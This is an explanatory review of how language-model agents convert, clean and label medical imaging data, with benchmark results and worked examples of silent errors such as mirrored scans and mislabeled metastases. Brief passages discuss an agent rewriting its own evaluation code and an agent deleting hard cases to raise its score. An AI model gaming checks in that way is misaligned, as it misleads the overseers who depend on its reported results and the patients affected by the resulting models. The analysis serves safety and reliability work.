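# Language-model agents in medical imaging data pipelines: safety and reliability

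## What an imaging pipeline is and what an agent does in it

A medical imaging model is a program that takes a scan and returns something a clinician can use, such as a probability of disease or the outline of a tumour. It learns from examples. Hospitals have plenty of these, but they keep them in archives meant for looking up one patient at a time, and building a model from such an archive takes a good deal of work. The imaging pipeline is the whole chain of steps from stored scans to a trained and tested model.

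Data scientists used to do this work by hand, in long consultation with clinicians. Language models running as agents can now do much of it. An agent is a language model that plans, runs code or other software tools, reads the results and continues until it judges the task done. Agents that work mainly by writing and running programs are called coding agents. Two widely used examples are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

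### From the archive to the clinic

When a patient with a kidney tumour has a CT scan, the hospital archives it in DICOM, the standard hospital format for medical images. DICOM stores pixels together with descriptive fields, such as the patient's name and number, the date, the scanner, the distance between neighbouring pixels and the position of each slice in the body. One CT scan usually fills several hundred DICOM files, one per slice. An authorised person exports the files and removes the fields that identify the patient. This is harder than it sounds because the descriptive fields can reveal personal details that nobody thought to look for, as Tzanis, Adams and colleagues (2025) point out in *Agentic systems in radiology*.

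Conversion then stacks the slices, in the right order and orientation, into one three-dimensional grid. Each cell of the grid is a voxel, the counterpart of a pixel in a flat image, and holds a single number. In CT, the number reflects how strongly the tissue at that point absorbs X-rays. Voxels are often longer in one direction than in the others, for example 0.8 millimetres wide and 5 millimetres deep, and if a program loses this spacing information, it will get the size of the tumour wrong. *Towards Autonomous and Auditable Medical Imaging Model Development* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes AMID, a system of cooperating agents built for such work. AMID samples the raw files for shape, spacing, orientation and range of intensity before it chooses any method.

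The next step is to clean the data, because image folders contain duplicates, scans of the wrong body part and files that aren't images. Saha, Strong and colleagues (2025) reproduced these problems in *FedAgentBench*, a simulation built from 201 public datasets in which agents prepare data from several hospitals for joint training. They mixed notes, spreadsheets and log files in with the images. In each dataset, they also duplicated two to five samples, added two to five images that did not belong, and deliberately mislabeled two to five more.

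The tumour also needs a label that means the same thing at every site. One hospital may record "clear cell carcinoma" where another writes "malignant" and a third writes "renal mass". Schema mapping is matching the fields and categories of one dataset to those of another. Label harmonisation is schema mapping applied to diagnoses, so that all sites use the same classes.

Then the developer divides the data into three sets. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to fit the training set. The developer compares versions of the model on the validation set and picks one. The test set is used only after all choices have been made, to estimate how well the model will do on new patients. The estimate is valid only if nothing from the test set has influenced development. Two scans of one person resemble each other more than scans of different people do, so careful developers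 use a patient-level split, which puts all images of a patient in the same set.

Such a split requires information that links images to patients. In *Can Coding Agents Build Robust Baselines?*, Moris and Orlando (2026) used a workflow that searched each dataset for patient, specimen or slide identifiers and grouped the images accordingly. Two of their three public challenges supplied no such identifiers, so the workflow divided those images at random. The privacy step at the start of the pipeline can cause the same problem. If the export deletes the patient number without replacing it with a neutral code, nobody later in the pipeline can tell which scans come from the same patient.

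During training, the model makes a prediction, and the program measures the error and slightly adjusts the parameters. The program repeats this through the whole training set many times. After the test, developers try the model on scans from other hospitals and, if it is meant to inform care, meet the legal requirements for medical devices. They use the model on patients whose diagnosis is still open only after completing these steps.

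### Measuring an outline

Many imaging models draw outlines. Their output is a segmentation mask, a marking of which pixels or voxels belong to a structure, and developers grade it against a reference mask, usually an expert's drawing, which they treat as correct. The commonest grade is the Dice score. If A is the set of voxels in the predicted mask and B the set in the reference mask, then

Dice = 2|A∩B| / (|A| + |B|),

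where the bars count voxels and A∩B is the part the two masks share. Suppose the reference marks 100 voxels as tumour, the model marks 80, and 60 of these lie inside the reference. Dice is then 2 × 60 / (80 + 100) = 0.67. Identical masks score 1 and masks that do not touch score 0.

In this example the model missed 40 voxels and wrongly added 20. The same 60 mistakes on an organ of 10,000 voxels would give a score of 0.997. A Dice score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the structure's size, and an average over many structures can hide total misses on the small ones. Dice also treats the reference as correct, so any mistakes in the reference affect the score. *Medical Image Segmentation Is Now Just Another Coding Task* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the share of masks with a Dice below 0.5 alongside the average, and counts those masks as failures.

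### What the agent does

Tzanis and colleagues describe a widely used pattern in which an agent cycles through thinking, acting and observing. In an imaging pipeline, the agent plans, writes code, runs it, reads the output (such as an error message, a table of file counts or a validation score) and revises the code or the plan.

*From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype from the radiology department of University Hospital Aachen that shows the cycle in its simplest form. A clinician types a request in ordinary language, for instance for help with skin lesions that prioritizes melanoma. The agent, a Claude model running in Claude Code, turns the request into a structured specification, which the clinician can check, and writes a first working version. It then gets up to 30 runs of half an hour each. In each run it makes one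 change to the code and retrains the model, keeping the change only if the validation score strictly improves. Runs that crash or take too long count as failed attempts. The agent can see all its earlier changes, including the rejected ones, but never has access to the test set.

A fixed script has no such cycle. It runs the same steps on every folder, and when it reaches a file its author did not foresee, it either stops or continues regardless. Automated machine learning, or AutoML, tries different options and compares scores, but only within a space that people have set beforehand, such as a range of learning rates and network sizes. An agent can try options outside that space. In one of the Aachen tasks, finding fractures in wrist X-rays, 425 training images had boxes drawn around the fractures, while 7,637 were labeled only as having a fracture or not. The request did not specify how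 to learn from both kinds of label at once, so the agent had to work that out in code. An AutoML system could have done so only if someone had thought of the combination in advance.

An agent that is allowed to rewrite any code could also rewrite the code that evaluates its work. Zhao and colleagues fixed the evaluation function and the rule for accepting changes before tuning began.

Systems differ widely in how much freedom they give an agent. In the most restricted ones, people prepare the tools and the agent calls them. *Agentic Large Language Models for Training-Free Neuro-Radiological Image Analysis* (2026) describes agents of this sort, which run existing programs to preprocess brain MRI scans, segment them and measure volumes, without training any models. In less restricted systems, the agent has the same kind of tools but must plan the sequence itself. Saha and colleagues tested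 both arrangements on 24 language models, all from 2025 or earlier, by giving them either step-by-step instructions or just the goal. Most models succeeded more often with step-by-step instructions, but the instructions made little difference for the strongest.

In the broadest role, the agent writes all the code. Cao and colleagues gave four coding agents a task description, labelled images and an ordinary processor, with no segmentation software or human help. When the agents were allowed to use neural networks, the median build took 5.8 hours, and the best programs came within about one percent of the average Dice score of nnU-Net, the standard specialist framework, on two-dimensional images. Moris and Orlando gave their agent an intermediate role. It wrote the task-specific code inside a ready-made training framework, while a researcher reviewed the output of every stage and started the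 experiments.

Tzanis and colleagues judge agents that call tools to be generally safer and more reliable, because the form of each call is controlled, and agents that write code to be more capable but more prone to error. Prior use is another reason to trust established tools more. If a well-known program for reading DICOM files flipped images left to right, some of its hundreds of users would have noticed, but nobody has yet used a program that an agent has just written.

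### Errors that raise no alarm

Some mistakes are easy to notice because they cause an error. If the agent's code looks for a column named "diagnosis" but the column is named "dx" in the hospital's table, the program stops and prints the missing name. The agent reads the message and corrects the line, which takes a minute.

A silent failure is a wrong result produced without a crash, a warning or a failed test. Saha and colleagues observed one when agents had to sort skin lesions into benign and malignant. Some agents put both "nevus", an ordinary mole, and "melanoma metastasis", a cancer that has spread, into the benign class. Every image still has a label and the folders have the right names, so training starts without an error. Liu and colleagues describe the general danger as pipelines that are "technically executable but medically inappropriate".

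The agent's cycle gives little protection against silent failures, because it relies on feedback and these failures produce none. If the validation images have the same wrong labels as the training images, a model can even score higher for classifying a metastasis as benign, and a rule that keeps whatever raises the validation score will keep the mistake.

Such an error also spreads more widely than a doctor's. A radiologist's misreading affects one scan, and a colleague who looks at it the next day may well catch the mistake. A labelling mistake in the pipeline enters the model's parameters, so the model tends to repeat it for every patient with the mislabelled condition, in every hospital that installs a copy, and running the model again on the same scan gives the same answer.

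The Aachen group found a related problem in a model that detects pneumothorax, which is air leaked into the space around the lung. Doctors treat it by inserting a chest drain, so drains and disease often appear together in the training images, and a model can learn to look for the drain. Images with a drain accounted for 40 percent of the model's false alarms, where Zhao and colleagues would have expected 16 percent if drains had played no part. After a clinician's knowledge of the problem was used in development, the figure was 19 percent. The problem came from the data rather than from any one reading, and it affected patients with drains as a group.

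### How far hospitals use such agents

Unlike agents that build models, much of what people call agentic AI in medicine acts in the care of individual patients, by drafting notes, entering orders or writing to the medical record. A mistake there usually affects one patient at a time and appears where a clinician may see it. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the systems it reviewed consistently kept human approval for high-risk or irreversible actions. Evidence on these agents applies to agents that build models where the two share a mechanism, such as access to identifiable data or a busy person approving the output. The tasks are too different for error rates to carry over.

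Adoption figures for AI in general also need to be distinguished from those for agents. Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* reports that 75 percent of 120 US health systems surveyed used at least one AI application of any kind, up from 59 percent the year before. Pennic's *Why Hospitals Are Choosing Efficiency Over ‘Agentic’ AI Hype in 2025* reported in December 2025 that the research firm KLAS had found one organisation using agents among those it interviewed.

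Since then, most progress has been outside imaging. In *AI agents in clinical practice*, Xu, Ko and Kvedar (2026) found that early deployments were concentrated in administrative work, and they found no peer-reviewed evaluation of most of the agents they catalogued. AuntMinnieEurope's *Agentic AI is off the leash* reports a conference talk by Rowland Illing, chief medical officer of Amazon Web Services. He described agents handling scheduling and consent in several Finnish counties, and a Portuguese system that had triaged more than 40,000 callers, with nurses reviewing its decisions. Illing's company sells computing to health systems, so he has a commercial interest in these claims. He also gave an example closer to imaging, saying that the company behind medavis, a European radiology platform, now has agents write most of its code and people sign it off.

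The research is also at an early stage. The survey by Xu, Li and colleagues covers 223 studies, from a search that ended in October 2025. Of these, 103 relied on benchmarks, 38 on simulations and 30 on existing patient data, while six were pilot deployments and six followed patients prospectively. In radiology, *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* counts fewer than ten studies that meet strict criteria, and none that shows a prospective benefit across several hospitals.

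The Aachen prototype is probably about as close to hospital use as any published agent that builds imaging models. Six clinicians tried it through a web page, on public datasets and, for authorised radiology staff, on the hospital's own hip X-rays of children. All six found communication with the agent efficient and wanted extensive external testing before anyone used a model built this way on patients. Kaustav Bera, a trainee in abdominal imaging at Case Western Reserve University, has also been trying out Claude Code and Codex on radiology problems with colleagues, according to Carey's interview with him, *Imaging fellow tries vibe coding to solve radiology challenges*. Tzanis and colleagues note that using an agent purely for research requires no approval as a medical device, although in Europe such studies still need ethics approval. A research group inside a hospital can therefore use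 an agent on its scans without the agent appearing in any register of approved devices, and surveys of what hospitals buy would probably miss it too.

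## Converting and cleaning the images

The kidney patient's CT scan reaches the agent as a folder of DICOM files. The agent has to select the right scan and convert it into a single three-dimensional grid with the orientation and units the model requires. Good programs for each step have existed for years, so the agent mostly has to choose among them, set their options and notice when a scan doesn't suit them. Most mistakes at this stage still produce a file that opens normally.

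### Choosing the series

One scanner visit produces several series, which are sets of images taken or processed with different settings. A kidney CT may include a rough positioning image, a scan before contrast dye is injected, another while the dye fills the arteries, and a later one. The agent must identify which of these the model needs. The obvious method is to search the description field for a word such as "arterial" and take the first match.

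Descriptions are a weak basis for this choice. Kujawa, Fernández‑Patón and colleagues (2026), in *Automated identification of MRI series using a hierarchical modular machine-learning pipeline*, point out that hospitals use their own names for series, that fields are often missing or wrong, and that anonymisation may alter or remove them. Fields can also contradict each other. *Automated Classification of Body MRI Sequence Type Using Convolutional Neural Networks* gives the example of a header with "MRI Brain" in one field and "MRI Abdomen" in another. The scanner fills in such fields from a preset, and a busy technologist may correct only some of them.

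Choosing the wrong series doesn't trigger an error, because a late scan has the same format as an early one and the model can train on either. Checking the image as well as the header helps identify the right series. *Revisiting Integration of Image and Metadata for DICOM Series Classification* (2026) found that a classifier designed to combine the two handled missing header fields better.

*NeuroPilot* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of an agent at this step. The agent sorted and converted brain MRI from 17 research cohorts into BIDS, a standard layout and naming scheme for brain scans. It recognises DICOM files by a signature inside the file, since many have no extension. It then lists every kind of series in the whole cohort, because a list made from one person would miss scans that only some people had. It uses the headers to write rules that assign each series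 a BIDS name, tests the rules on one person's scans, converts everyone's scans, and checks that no kind of scan has been lost. Before converting anything, it sends all open decisions to a human reviewer in a single request.

Conversion succeeded for 96.5 to 99.8 percent of each cohort, and Chen and colleagues traced every failure to faulty source files. They report that the agent classified all the converted scans correctly. Hospital archives would probably be harder, because research scans usually follow a fixed protocol and have more consistent series names. Every dataset passed the validator, but it checks only names and layout, so it would accept a wrong scan under a valid name.

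*CyberNeuro* (2026) describes an agent that converts the images and gives them BIDS names in one request, and lists not having to handle the files between those steps as an advantage for the user. This saves work, but it also removes a point at which someone might have looked at the files.

### From slices to a volume

Many training programs read NIfTI, a format that stores the whole volume in one file, along with a small matrix that converts a voxel's place in the grid into a position in millimetres. If the agent writes its own converter and saves only the pixel values, the matrix is lost and later programs can't determine those positions from the file. To build the volume, the agent also has to sort the slices by their recorded position in the body. Sorting by file name can put them in the wrong order, because "slice_10" comes before "slice_2" alphabetically. The error is obvious when the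 volume is viewed from the side, but each slice still looks normal on its own.

Missing slices are harder to notice. A transfer may cut off the lower part of a chest CT while a header summary, based on the planned scan, still shows full coverage. Avelar (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Verdicts*, tested whether models that read both images and text would catch this. He removed or shifted slices by known amounts in 60 pairs of chest CT series from a US lung screening trial, then asked each model to admit or refuse each pair based on a picture.

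The timing of a false header strongly affected whether the models accepted defective images. Of the defective images that Claude Haiku 5.5 had refused from the picture alone, it accepted 2 percent when a false header came with the picture and 91 percent when the same header came after its answer. For Nemotron-3.5-VL, the figures were 43 and 100 percent. Asking the models to confirm their decision reversed none of 1,072 correct refusals, so pressure alone does not explain the reversals.

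An agent that inspects an image and then calls a tool to read the header receives the evidence in the harmful order. When Avelar delivered the header as a tool result, Haiku still reversed 52 percent of its correct detections. A one-sentence instruction to trust the image over the header cut the models' reversals to 9 percent or less. But a simple rule that compared the extent and brightness of the two series did better than all of these approaches. It missed one of 360 artificially damaged views and none of 48 views of real mismatches. An agent can run such a rule quickly, so it has no good reason to judge coverage by eye.

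### Left and right

DICOM coordinates increase towards the patient's left and back, while NIfTI coordinates increase towards the right and front, so a correct conversion reverses both axes. If the agent's code reverses neither, the patient appears rotated by 180 degrees, which someone will probably notice because the face points the wrong way. If the agent then tries to fix this with a single front-to-back flip, the face points the correct way but the patient's left and right are swapped.

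A mirrored brain scan can look normal because the brain is nearly symmetrical, whereas in a mirrored abdominal scan a radiologist would see at once that the liver is on the wrong side.

The flip may not show up in the Dice score either. Suppose a model outlines a brain tumour with a Dice of 0.90, and the agent has mirrored both the images and the reference masks. The overlap and the sizes of both masks are unchanged, so Dice is still 0.90, but the tumour is now on the other side of the head. If the agent has mirrored only the masks, the effect depends on the structure. A whole brain of 1,000,000 voxels might share 960,000 of them with its mirror image, giving a Dice of 0.96, which most developers would accept. A tumour that lies entirely on one side shares no voxels with its mirror image, so its Dice is 0.

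Chen and colleagues planted defects, including flips, in 400 scans from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a large research cohort, and also included 100 intact scans. The step that checks for flips also checks for two kinds of misalignment. Across all three, it caught 91.6 percent of mild defects and 95.3 percent of severe ones, with no false alarms, but it is unclear how many flips it caught. The agent's test for flips relies on the header, so it is unreliable if the header is also wrong.

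In the infant cohort, diffusion scans from one scanner model were misaligned with the anatomical scans, and the automated checks on the finished tables of brain connections did not detect the problem.

Indirect evidence also suggests that agents find geometry difficult. In *MedImageOSWorld* (2026), agents operated simulated scanner consoles with mouse and keyboard. Their success fell sharply when they had to use flat views to work out a position, orientation and extent in the patient's coordinates. Planning a scan differs from converting one, but both require keeping track of directions in the body.

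### Voxel spacing and resampling

A lesion that covers 1,000 voxels, each 0.8 by 0.8 by 5 millimetres, has a volume of 3.2 mL. If the voxel spacing is lost, much software defaults to 1-millimetre cubes, and the same lesion measures 1 mL. The Dice score stays the same because it is calculated from voxel counts, regardless of voxel size. If the spacing is intact for the first scan but missing for the follow-up, an unchanged lesion seems to have shrunk by 69 percent, and a doctor could mistake that for a response to treatment.

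Developers usually want all scans to have the same voxel spacing, so the agent resamples them, which means calculating new voxel values on a different grid. It can blend neighbouring values in an image but not in a mask, because mask values are codes. If 1 stands for kidney, 2 for tumour and 3 for cyst, blending gives a new voxel halfway between kidney and cyst the value 2, so the mask shows a thin layer of tumour where the patient has none. The usual remedy is to copy the nearest voxel's code. Many image functions blend by default, and an agent that calls the same function for image and mask gets no warning.

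Another common shortcut is to resize every scan to the same number of voxels, such as 128 in each direction. This suits the neural network, but it makes a child's kidney and an adult's look about the same size, and a lesion a few millimetres wide may disappear. The program still runs, and the only sign of the problem may be that the model is poor at finding small tumours.

### Intensity

CT has a fixed scale, the Hounsfield scale, on which air is about -1000 and water is 0. DICOM files usually store other numbers and give the conversion in two header fields:

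Hounsfield value = slope × stored value + intercept.

With a slope of 1 and an intercept of -1024, a stored value of 1064 becomes 40, which is typical of soft tissue. If the agent leaves out the intercept, the result stays at 1064, a value typical of bone. The usual display range for soft tissue runs from about -160 to 240, so every organ appears white. Air, stored as 24, falls inside the range and appears grey. This mistake is easy to make because Pydicom, a popular Python library for reading DICOM, returns the stored values unless the programmer asks for the conversion.

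A missing intercept won't stop the program. If the program cuts off all values above 240, as CT programs often do, a liver at 100 and a tumour in it at 60 both become 240. The model then can't learn to tell them apart, though anyone who opens the picture will see that something is wrong. If the program instead stretches each scan between its own lowest and highest values, the missing intercept cancels out and the picture looks normal. The mistake then does no harm until a later step uses a fixed threshold. For example, programs that measure calcium in the heart's arteries commonly count values above 130, and without the intercept they would count nearly the whole heart as calcium.

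The opposite mistake is to convert twice. If a hospital has already exported Hounsfield values and the agent subtracts 1024 again, soft tissue at 40 drops to -984 and looks like air.

MRI values have no fixed scale like CT's. The same tissue can have a value of 300 on one scanner and 900 on another, so applying a fixed CT range to MRI gives arbitrary results. The agent has to standardise each MRI scan separately.

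### How well agents prepare images

*NeuroAgent* (Zhong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that prepares four kinds of brain scan. A central agent turns a request into an ordered plan and adds steps the user has not mentioned. For example, functional MRI, which records brain activity, needs an anatomical scan as a reference, so the plan includes one. Specialised agents then write short programs that call established tools. If a program crashes, the system returns the error log to the agent that wrote it, which revises the code and tries again. If the program finishes, a validator checks that the expected files are there in the expected form. The system refers any remaining problems to a person.

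The group tested 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, on 33 preprocessing cases. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, passed 28 cases (84.8 percent), and three others each passed 24 (72.7 percent). These four models almost always wrote valid code that called the right tool. They failed more often on requirements specific to a step, such as recording the direction in which the scanner had read out the data.

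The agents did worse at data integration, which required building a table that listed the files from each kind of scan for each person and date. Most of the capable models got three or four of eight tables right (37.5 to 50 percent). One of them, gpt-oss, got half of its tables wrong even though every path led to a real file and no row appeared twice, so checking that the files exist would not have caught the errors.

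With so few cases, the percentages are rough. The tests also checked only code, paths and tables, not the images themselves, so a program that called the right tool on the right folder but mirrored the result could have passed. Zhong and colleagues trained classifiers on images the system had prepared from 1,470 people in ADNI. Using these images and clinical data together, the classifiers separated Alzheimer's patients from healthy people well, with an AUC of 0.95 (the chance that the model ranks a random patient above a random healthy person). This is evidence that the images kept useful information, but not that their geometry was right, because a model can learn about as well from brains that are all mirrored.

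The paper acknowledges this gap: "Success in execution does not imply correctness in science." It reports that error recovery works for common failures, such as syntax errors and wrong paths, but may not work for rare ones, such as extreme image artefacts. A badly distorted scan may go through every tool without an error message.

Newer models do much better, and a later benchmark from the same group does examine the images. *NIBench* (Zhong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) ran 19 models on 56 brain imaging tasks and compared the results with reference outputs, including the position of the grid in the body. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.994 out of 1 when it had a written protocol with the tools, steps and settings, and 0.949 without one. The best open-weight scores were 0.845 with the protocol and 0.658 without. This suggests that hospitals that want to run an open-weight model on their own computers,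 to keep scans in the building, should at least give it a detailed protocol.

Twelve of the tasks contained faulty inputs, such as corrupted images, which the agent had to report. Some of these faults cause no software error. With the protocol, the three best models lost only a few points, all on these tasks. The scans came from only 35 people in public datasets, and each model had one attempt per condition. Even so, the best agents can evidently carry out a standard procedure on good brain scans. The remaining doubt is mostly about bad scans and procedures that aren't written down.

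The strongest evidence in favour of agents comes from *Simple Agents Outperform Experts in Biomedical Imaging Workflow Optimization* (Wang, Horstmann and colleagues, 2025). In this study, an agent based on GPT-4.1 wrote code to prepare images for three existing tools and clean up their output. One tool finds fluorescent spots, one outlines cells and one outlines structures in medical images. The agent tested its code on 25 to 100 labelled images, received a score and tried again. The study compared the agent's code, which took a day or two to produce, with the official code from each tool's developers, which had taken weeks to months.

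| Tool and measure | Developers' code | Agent's code |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris, spots (F1, maximum 1) | 0.841 | 0.867 |
| Cellpose, cells (average precision, maximum 1) | 0.402 | 0.409 |
| MedSAM, skin lesions (Dice plus a boundary score, maximum 2) | 0.820 | 0.971 |

The reported figures somewhat overstate the agent's performance, because Wang and colleagues chose 15 programs by their validation scores and then reported the best test score among them. In their 2026 supplement, 95.5 percent of good candidates for MedSAM and 80.5 percent for Cellpose beat the developers' code on test images, so those gains were not luck. For Polaris, only 10.5 percent did. The agent also won an added test on X-rays, by 0.880 to 0.750, but MedSAM's official code has to handle many kinds of image, while the agent could tailor its code to one.

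These results are compatible with NeuroAgent's. Wang's agent received a score after every attempt, so if it scaled intensities badly, the score fell and it could try something else. The images were also two-dimensional and in a standard format, with no slices to order and no voxel spacing to lose. Agents seem to be very good at image preparation when mistakes lower a score they can see. More attempts don't help when a mistake leaves the score unchanged, as wrong spacing and mirrored scans can.

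### Cleaning that removes the wrong cases

The last operation is to remove duplicates and unusable files. To find exact copies, an agent should compare pixel values rather than whole files, because two exports of one scan may have different headers. Looking for similar images is riskier, because neighbouring slices are similar, and so are two scans of a tumour that has not grown in a year. Deleting the second scan as a duplicate would remove the evidence that the tumour is stable.

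"Unusable" is even harder to define. Some files are clearly unusable, such as an empty image or a knee scan in a folder of kidney scans. But a scan can also look bad because the patient was in pain, confused or very young and could not lie still, or because a metal implant left streaks across it. The hospital will still scan such patients after it installs the model, and a model trained without scans like theirs is likely to do worse on them.

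Deleting blurred scans makes the model look better than it is. Suppose a model finds 90 percent of tumours on clear scans and 50 percent on blurred ones, and that 20 of 100 patients with tumours have blurred scans. It finds 72 + 10 = 82 of the 100 tumours. If the agent removes the blurred scans before the test, the reported figure rises to 90 percent, although the model has not changed. An agent that is trying to raise its score and can decide which scans are unusable therefore has an incentive to delete difficult cases.

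Statistical rules for outliers carry a similar risk. NeuroPilot flags a scan if its alignment with a standard brain is more than two standard deviations below its cohort's average. If the scores follow a bell curve, this rule flags about 2.3 percent of scans even when all of them are good. Among 600 people in ADNI, it flagged 2.7 percent.

The flagged people's cortex was, on average, about one standard deviation thinner than the others'. Chen and colleagues take this as proof that the rule finds scans with unreliable measurements. The alignment scores agreed closely with a separate quality measure, which supports their interpretation. But Alzheimer's disease also thins the cortex, and a shrunken brain fits a standard template less well, so the rule may also be picking out the sickest people. The comparison can't distinguish between the two explanations. If the second is even partly right,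 automatic exclusion would remove people with advanced disease from a dataset collected to study it.

Agents can also reject scans that have nothing wrong with them. In one of Avelar's two display layouts, Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 55 percent of the intact pairs based on the picture alone. Some agents in *MedImageOSWorld* changed scan settings that were already adequate.

NeuroPilot limits the damage by leaving the source files unchanged, asking a person before it excludes a patient, and listing all excluded patients at the end. The list is most useful if someone then compares these patients with the rest by diagnosis, age and scanner. Each exclusion may look reasonable on its own, and only the comparison would show a pattern, such as half of the excluded patients coming from the emergency department.

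## Matching fields and labels across hospitals

After conversion, the kidney patient's scan has the same format as scans from other hospitals, but its label may still mean something different. A model that separates benign from malignant tumours needs every hospital's labels sorted into those two classes. "Clear cell carcinoma" is a cancer, so it belongs under "malignant". But a "renal mass" may be benign or malignant, so an agent that assigns it to either class is adding a diagnosis that no doctor made.

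### How hospitals' records differ

The most visible differences are in wording. In MIDRC, a US repository of medical images, 97 study descriptions cover more than 138,000 studies and another 1,300 descriptions cover the rest, according to *Boosting Medical Visual Understanding From Multi-Granular Language Learning* (2025). Clinicians may also mix languages, as they do with Korean and English in the Seoul National University Hospital notes that Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) used in *Development and Validation of Human-AI Collaborative Workflow in SNOMED CT Mapping*. The meaning of abbreviations there depends on the department. In cardiology, "PCI" is a procedure to open a narrowed heart artery, but it may mean something else in other departments.

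Numeric codes are riskier than words because a wrong code looks just like a right one. Kim, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Semiautomated Data Harmonization Pipeline*, matched survey questions from eight US health projects. In their example, Florida is number 10 on one list of birth states and 9 on another, because only the first list puts the District of Columbia in alphabetical order. *Sharing standardized image-derived data in computational pathology using DICOM* (2026) describes the same problem in masks for pathology images, where one pixel value can stand for dead tissue in one dataset and supporting tissue in another, with nothing in the file to tell them apart.

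Even identical labels can mean different things in different datasets. *VoxTell* (2025) describes some datasets in which "left ventricle" means the muscular wall of the heart chamber and others in which it means the blood inside. "Kidney" may or may not include tumours and cysts. This matters for the kidney patient because a model trained on both conventions sees contradictory examples of whether a tumour is part of the organ.

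Sites also differ in how detailed their labels are. Among the public blood vessel datasets that *Taurus* (2026) compares, one labels 23 vessels and zones separately, while another has a single mask for all of them. An agent can merge the 23 classes into one, but it can't recover them from the single mask without going back to the images.

Sometimes the meaning of a field is missing. In *Label Agreement Does Not Measure Authorization*, Sabbaghziarani, Baker and colleagues (2026) built and audited an agent that combined two brain imaging cohorts of people with schizophrenia and healthy controls. A column named "Dx" held diagnosis codes, with no record of whether 0 or 1 meant schizophrenia. Another, "CPZ", held antipsychotic doses in an unverified unit.

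### From source classes to target classes

To match labels, an agent lists every class that each site uses, including variant spellings, and chooses target classes that suit the model's purpose. A screening tool may need only "benign" and "malignant", while a tool for planning treatment may need the type of tumour. The agent then assigns each source class to a target, resolves conflicts such as one word with two meanings, and applies the resulting table of matches to the files.

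Errors of form break the rules of the table, as when the agent leaves out a class, gives it two targets, or invents a target that isn't on the list. A short program can find all of these by checking that every source class appears exactly once, with a permitted target. Without that check, these errors can also go unnoticed. If the agent leaves out "melanoma metastasis", its code may give those images an empty label, and a later step may drop them. Counting the images before and after would reveal the loss.

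A mapping table can follow every formal rule and still give a label the wrong meaning. For example, a table that maps "melanoma metastasis" to "benign" can cover every source label, use only permitted target labels and keep every image. Detecting the error requires knowing that a metastasis is malignant.

### FedAgentBench

The broadest test of agents at this step is FedAgentBench, which Saha and colleagues published in September 2025. It simulates federated learning, in which each hospital trains on its own data and shares only updates to the model. Its 201 datasets represent hospital collections and cover six image types: 63 sets of retinal photographs, 33 of ultrasound, 32 of X-rays, 28 of MRI, 25 of skin images and 20 of tissue slides.

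A user describes a task, such as detecting skin cancer. An agent at the central server sends the request to every simulated hospital, where another agent reads descriptions of the local datasets and offers any that fit. The server then selects hospitals. At each one, one agent cleans the folders, which contain the stray files, duplicates and wrong labels described earlier, and another maps the local labels to shared classes. Agents at the server then choose one of 40 training algorithms and start training. The agents exchange only settings, file paths and status signals, and never handle raw images.

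Saha and colleagues scored each step separately. For cleaning, they measured how well the agent organised folders, removed duplicates and standardised formats. None of these scores measures how many of the deliberately wrong labels the agent found. For mapping, the main score was the share of label assignments that matched the correct table. For training, they checked that the agent had written valid configuration files, initialised the process and logged a start signal.

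These are the dermatology results for five of the 24 models with step-by-step guidance:

| Model | Duplicates removed | Labels mapped exactly | Training started |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Qwen QwQ 32B | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.42 |

GPT-4.1 almost always managed to start training, although it mapped only 61 percent of labels correctly. The check for whether training started does not depend on the labels, so a run with wrong labels can pass it.

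The benchmark also counts classes with ambiguous mappings, which made up 35 percent of classes for GPT-4.1. This suggests that most of its shortfall came from classes without one clear target, which a program could have caught, and that only about 4 percent of classes had a clear but wrong target. When the agents received only the goal, GPT-4.1 still scored 0.61 for mapping, while DeepSeek-V3 fell to 0.81 and QwQ to 0.57.

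Label harmonisation was the hardest step for most agents, harder than cleaning, training or selecting hospitals. On tissue slides, with step-by-step guidance, only GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 completed it in all five runs. Eight of the 24 models failed every time.

Saha and colleagues sort the failures into six types, several of which would be easy to notice. Some agents produced irrelevant text. When asked to select a skin cancer dataset, Gemma 3 27B returned philosophical monologues and tutorials on freelancing. Some reasoning models kept reasoning about whether to choose a dataset but did not open the file that described it. Others skipped steps in multi-step tasks or chose the wrong kind of data, such as ultrasound for a task on tissue slides.

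The other two types, a lack of medical knowledge and overconfidence, are the dangerous ones for mapping. Unsure agents often gave a plausible answer instead of expressing doubt. The paper's example is mapping both "nevus" and "melanoma metastasis" to "benign".

All 24 models are now old, so the scores are a poor guide to how often a current agent would make this mistake.

### The effect of one wrong assignment

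Suppose a hospital has 600 images of nevi, 300 of melanomas and 100 of metastases (cancer that has spread), and the agent maps the metastases to "benign". The table now lists 700 benign and 300 malignant images. A model that reproduces these labels perfectly has a reported sensitivity (the share of malignant cases it finds) of 100 percent. But it finds only 300 of the 400 malignant images, so its true sensitivity is 75 percent, and one in seven of the images it calls benign shows a metastasis.

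Suppose a better model flags all 400. Measured against the wrong labels, it appears to raise 100 false alarms among 700 benign images. Its reported specificity, the share of benign images it does not flag, drops to 86 percent, while the worse model's stays at 100 percent. An agent that compares the two on these labels will discard the better model. A dermatologist who looked through the supposed false alarms would quickly see what they had in common, but an agent that works only from the scores has no reason to open the images.

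Reversed codes are harder still to detect, because a consistent mapping error may not lower a classifier's score. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues swapped every diagnosis in their schizophrenia data and retrained the classifier. Its AUC didn't change, because it had learned to separate the same two groups under exchanged names. When they instead shuffled half of the rows, so that many diagnoses were matched to the wrong person's scan, AUC fell by 0.13 in one cohort and 0.26 in the other.

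### Newer models and clinical standards

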